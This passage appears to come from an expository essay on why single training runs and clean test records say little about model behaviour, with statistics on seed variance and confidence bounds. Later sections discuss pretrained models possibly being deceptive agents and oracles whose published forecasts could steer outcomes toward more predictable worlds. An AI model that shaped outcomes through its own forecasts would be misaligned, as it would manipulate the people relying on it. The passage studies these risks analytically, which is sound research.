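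A model's score can vary little between repeated runs but change more when the questions change or the model is retrained. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images, reports standard deviations below half a point across three runs of one model. It warns against using such figures to compare two models, because every run uses the same questions, and a new set would usually change the scores more. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied retraining with 25 copies of an image generator, scored by how closely the statistics of their images matched those of real photographs. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same copy. Drawing ten times as many images from one copy would cut the sampling noise by a factor of about 3.2 but would not reduce the differences between copies.

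### A change of seed worth 7.7 points

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes before retraining one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with new random seeds. The three runs used the same data and settings. Each model answered the same 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely next token so that random sampling could not affect the answers.

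| Run | Average score | Score on logic | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| Second seed | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| Third seed | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions. A benchmark of this size has a sampling error of about ±3.4 points, which reflects only the choice of questions. They put the variation between training runs at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% range, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 between the runs, so the ratio is closer to two and a half. Some of the 4.4 could be luck on these particular questions, as in Jordan's study of image classifiers, but such luck would contribute at most about 1.7 points, leaving a real standard deviation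 of about 4.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and even that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. Two runs scored about 76 and one did much worse, so the pipeline may instead work well most of the time and occasionally fail. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

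Other behaviour hardly differed between the three models. All of them reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. The similar lengths are better evidence of consistency than the language figures, which were already at their maximum and had little room to vary. The same pipeline therefore produced consistent reasoning habits, but how often a model finished its answer in the requested form varied by chance.

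Asking one model more questions cannot make up for having only one run. Suppose a team wants to know a pipeline's average accuracy, which is about 75%, and the true accuracy of its models has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the team tests m models on N questions in total, with different questions for each, the variance of its estimate is

(standard deviation between runs)² / m + 0.75 × 0.25 / N

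With one model and 1,000 questions, the estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points. Asking that model 100,000 questions reduces the error only to 4.0 points. Asking four models 250 questions each, still 1,000 in total, reduces it to 2.4 points.

A developer about to release one model can test it directly, and may not care how models from the same pipeline behave on average. Retraining can still help the developer choose which prompts to test. If retrained copies have equal held-out scores but disagree about some kind of prompt, those scores don't show how the model being released will handle it.

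### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a share p of all possible runs would produce a model with some bad behaviour. The probability that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest share that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without the behaviour | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
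|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If none of ten retrained models shows the behaviour, up to 26% of training runs could still show it. With 100 models, the upper limit is 3%. Even 100 runs would probably miss a behaviour as rare as the one found in only one of 512 maze agents.

The formula applies to prompts as well as training runs, but the two kinds of trial support different conclusions. Ten thousand good answers from one model count as ten thousand trials of that model but only one trial of the training pipeline, so 95% of other runs of the pipeline could still misbehave.

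For a single model, the bound covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Before fine-tuning, the models in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 Greek questions, which puts the rate below 0.3%. But the questions covered mathematics, common sense and logic, so the bound doesn't apply to a request for a Greek poem. Asking one question 1,000 times would give a bound for that question only.

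The bound can extend to prompts from another source if someone knows how the two sources differ. If no prompt is more than w times as common in use as in the test source, the failure rate in use is at most w times the failure rate in testing. For example, 10,000 test prompts without a failure give a bound of 0.03%, so if w is 10, the bound in use is 0.3%. If people use a kind of prompt that the test source could never produce, no value of w is large enough, and there is no bound. Held-out loss likewise places no limit on behaviour after zero-probability prefixes. In practice, nobody can calculate w for everything people might type into a language model.

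Many safety tests use prompts that experts wrote because they expected the model to fail on them. These prompts are not a random sample of any population, so the formula doesn't apply. The results can still be persuasive, because finding no failures in a skilled search is better evidence than finding none with the same number of easy prompts. How persuasive they are depends on how good the search was.

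### Why agreement between runs is ambiguous

If 100 retrained models all give the same answer to an unusual prompt, we can be fairly confident that the next run of that pipeline will give it too. But the training data may not have determined the answer. All the runs have the same architecture and optimizer, so they can prefer the same rule even when another fits the data equally well. Teney and colleagues' ordinary models, for example, all relied on the handwritten digit in each collage. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* points out that ordinary held-out evaluation does not measure which inductive biases a model has picked up.

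One equally accurate model that behaves differently is enough to show that the data did not determine the behaviour. Failing to find such a model is weaker evidence that the data did determine it, because the search covers only the methods that someone tried. This matters when a developer changes part of the pipeline, such as the optimizer. A new optimizer should still find the same solution if the data leave only one good solution, but if the result depended on the old optimizer's bias, the new one may produce a different model, and the results from the 100 earlier runs would then no longer apply.

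### What a predictor predicts

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, and many different systems could do that well. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list some of them, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that chooses from a repertoire of human authors, an agent with a goal of its own, and a model of the world that predicts what text the world will produce. They warn that if we know only that a model learned to predict, its behaviour outside the training distribution could be arbitrary.

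Even if the model is a predictor, what it predicts may be unclear. Suppose its training text ends in 2022, and a prompt begins with the name of a newspaper and a date in 2030. The model might predict what the newspaper will print in 2030. Or it might predict the text of a document written by 2022 that carries the 2030 date, which would probably be fiction. Both accounts fit the training text equally well, because none of it was written after 2022.

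The two accounts differ on whether an article dated 2030 could be genuine. Hubinger and colleagues tested this informally on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, by changing the dates on newspaper excerpts and asking it whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often accepted an excerpt with an earlier date but rejected it when the date was after 2022, which favours the second account. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report of success in the US midterm elections when it was dated to years without midterms. Hubinger and colleagues therefore drew only a weak conclusion.

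A stronger test would use articles published after the training data ended. Researchers could compare the probabilities the model gives to these and to invented articles that carry the same dates but were written before the cutoff. A model that predicts the real future should give the real articles higher probability. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, since the model might be predicting the future but doing it badly.

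Developers could also change the training so that the two accounts no longer fit equally well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest presenting the training text in date order, so that the model always has to predict documents later than any it has seen. Like adding photographs of birds in streets, this would help separate the two accounts, although the model would mostly get practice at predicting a short way ahead.

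In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a related ambiguity in oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If an oracle is widely trusted, its forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Imagine a share that will trade at 101 next month if nobody sees a forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast above 100, people buy and the price reaches 110. If it publishes one below 100, they sell and the price falls to 90. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effect of its own forecast. Such an oracle answers 101. A consequence-aware oracle takes that effect into account and answers 110 or 90, either of which comes true once published.

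Historical prices cannot distinguish an oracle that accounts for the effects of its forecasts from one that doesn't, because no forecast from the oracle affected those prices. Hubinger and colleagues add that the data contain no case in which a forecast should have moved a price but didn't, so training discourages neither kind of oracle. The difference matters because an oracle that accounts for its effects has to select between outcomes, and if it optimizes for accuracy, it may select whichever makes the world easier to predict.

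To tell a consequence-blind oracle from a consequence-aware one, a tester could ask the same question twice, saying once that everyone will see the answer and once that it will stay sealed until next month. The consequence-blind oracle would answer 101 both times, while the consequence-aware oracle would give a different answer when told the answer would be published. The test works only if the oracle treats what it is told as true. Rubi and Johannes also discuss training the model only on a small random share of its forecasts, which are hidden until the outcome is known. They point out that users who want an answer would probably reword the hidden question and ask it again, and the published reply could then move the price.

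Other accounts are harder to separate by questioning a model. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a model that predicts a fixed source, such as certain websites between 2015 and 2022, with a general inductor, which considers every computable process that might have produced its input, including a simulation of the world run by someone else. The two models would make the same predictions on ordinary documents but might differ on an input that seemed more likely in a simulation than in reality. Hubinger and colleagues expect that theory alone won't show how a model handles such inputs, so researchers will have to examine its internal workings.

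They are fairly hopeful that pretraining produces a plain predictor rather than a deceptive agent, because prediction is a simple goal. Once a model understands the world, the goal of predicting the next token adds very little complexity, whereas a goal such as satisfying human preferences adds much more. This argument concerns a bias common to every training run, so retraining with new seeds would not test it.

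### Whether large models converge

If training strongly favours one solution, large models might end up much alike however developers build them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that models' representations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each input, are becoming more alike. To compare two models, they find each input's nearest neighbours in both and calculate the share of neighbours the models have in common.

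Among 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. A second comparison, between language models and vision models, used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

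Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks are biased toward simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. If this is right, the near-optimal set shrinks as models improve, and many of the differences that earlier experiments found between small models may disappear at larger scales.

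The similarity is still limited. Between language and vision models it reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that 84% of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement. In a large sample, it is well above chance. The expected score for two unrelated models is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs, which gives 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs.

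*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that some of the apparent convergence between models comes from how researchers measure it. Many similarity scores rise with the length of the lists being compared, even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled the pairing of inputs between two models and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards convergence mostly disappeared from measures of overall structure. Models still overlapped significantly in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were.

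*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also raises a theoretical objection, proving that two models can make almost the same predictions with very different representations. In the models it considers, each input and each possible label has a vector, and a label's probability depends on how well the two vectors match. The proof makes a second model by rearranging the label vectors of the first. Lengthening all the label vectors then makes both models more confident in the same top answer, and the less likely labels, on which the models differ, stop affecting the KL divergence between their predictions.

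| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence between the models | Dissimilarity of representations (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.9996 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.9995 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |

The researchers designed these models by hand, so they also looked for the effect in trained ones. Two image classifiers trained with different seeds had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One represented trucks between cars and ships, and the other represented them between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so their predictions differed too. The pair therefore shows that models with similar losses can have different representations, but not that models with similar predictions can. The classifiers also had only two dimensions for representing ten categories. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations,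 as Huh and colleagues would expect.

Under stronger assumptions, models with similar predictions also have similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence guarantees this if the models never give any outcome an extremely small probability, but notes that this condition can be restrictive. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, if models have exactly equal next-token probabilities, certain regularities appear in all of them or in none. One such regularity is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". But the theorem requires the models to agree after every possible text, including the new prompts on which a tester would want to establish agreement.

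Even if two models' representations converged perfectly, the models could still behave differently. Suppose two bird classifiers represent each photograph by the same two numbers, one for the object's shape and one for its background. If one classifier's final layer uses the shape and the other's uses the background, they will agree on birds in woods and cars in cities but disagree about a bird in a street. Something close to this happened with the tumour images in Camelyon17, where retraining only the last layer of a network changed its accuracy on images from a new hospital.

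Different representations do not imply different behaviour either, since the models constructed in the proof had nearly identical outputs. Similarity measured on particular inputs, such as Wikipedia captions, is also weak evidence of how models compare on a jailbreak prompt. The models that Ai2 pretrained from one data recipe had almost equal losses, but Chang and colleagues found that they differed in which jailbreaks they refused after the same safety training. Comparing representations on the new prompts would be more informative, but anyone who has those prompts can compare the models' answers directly.
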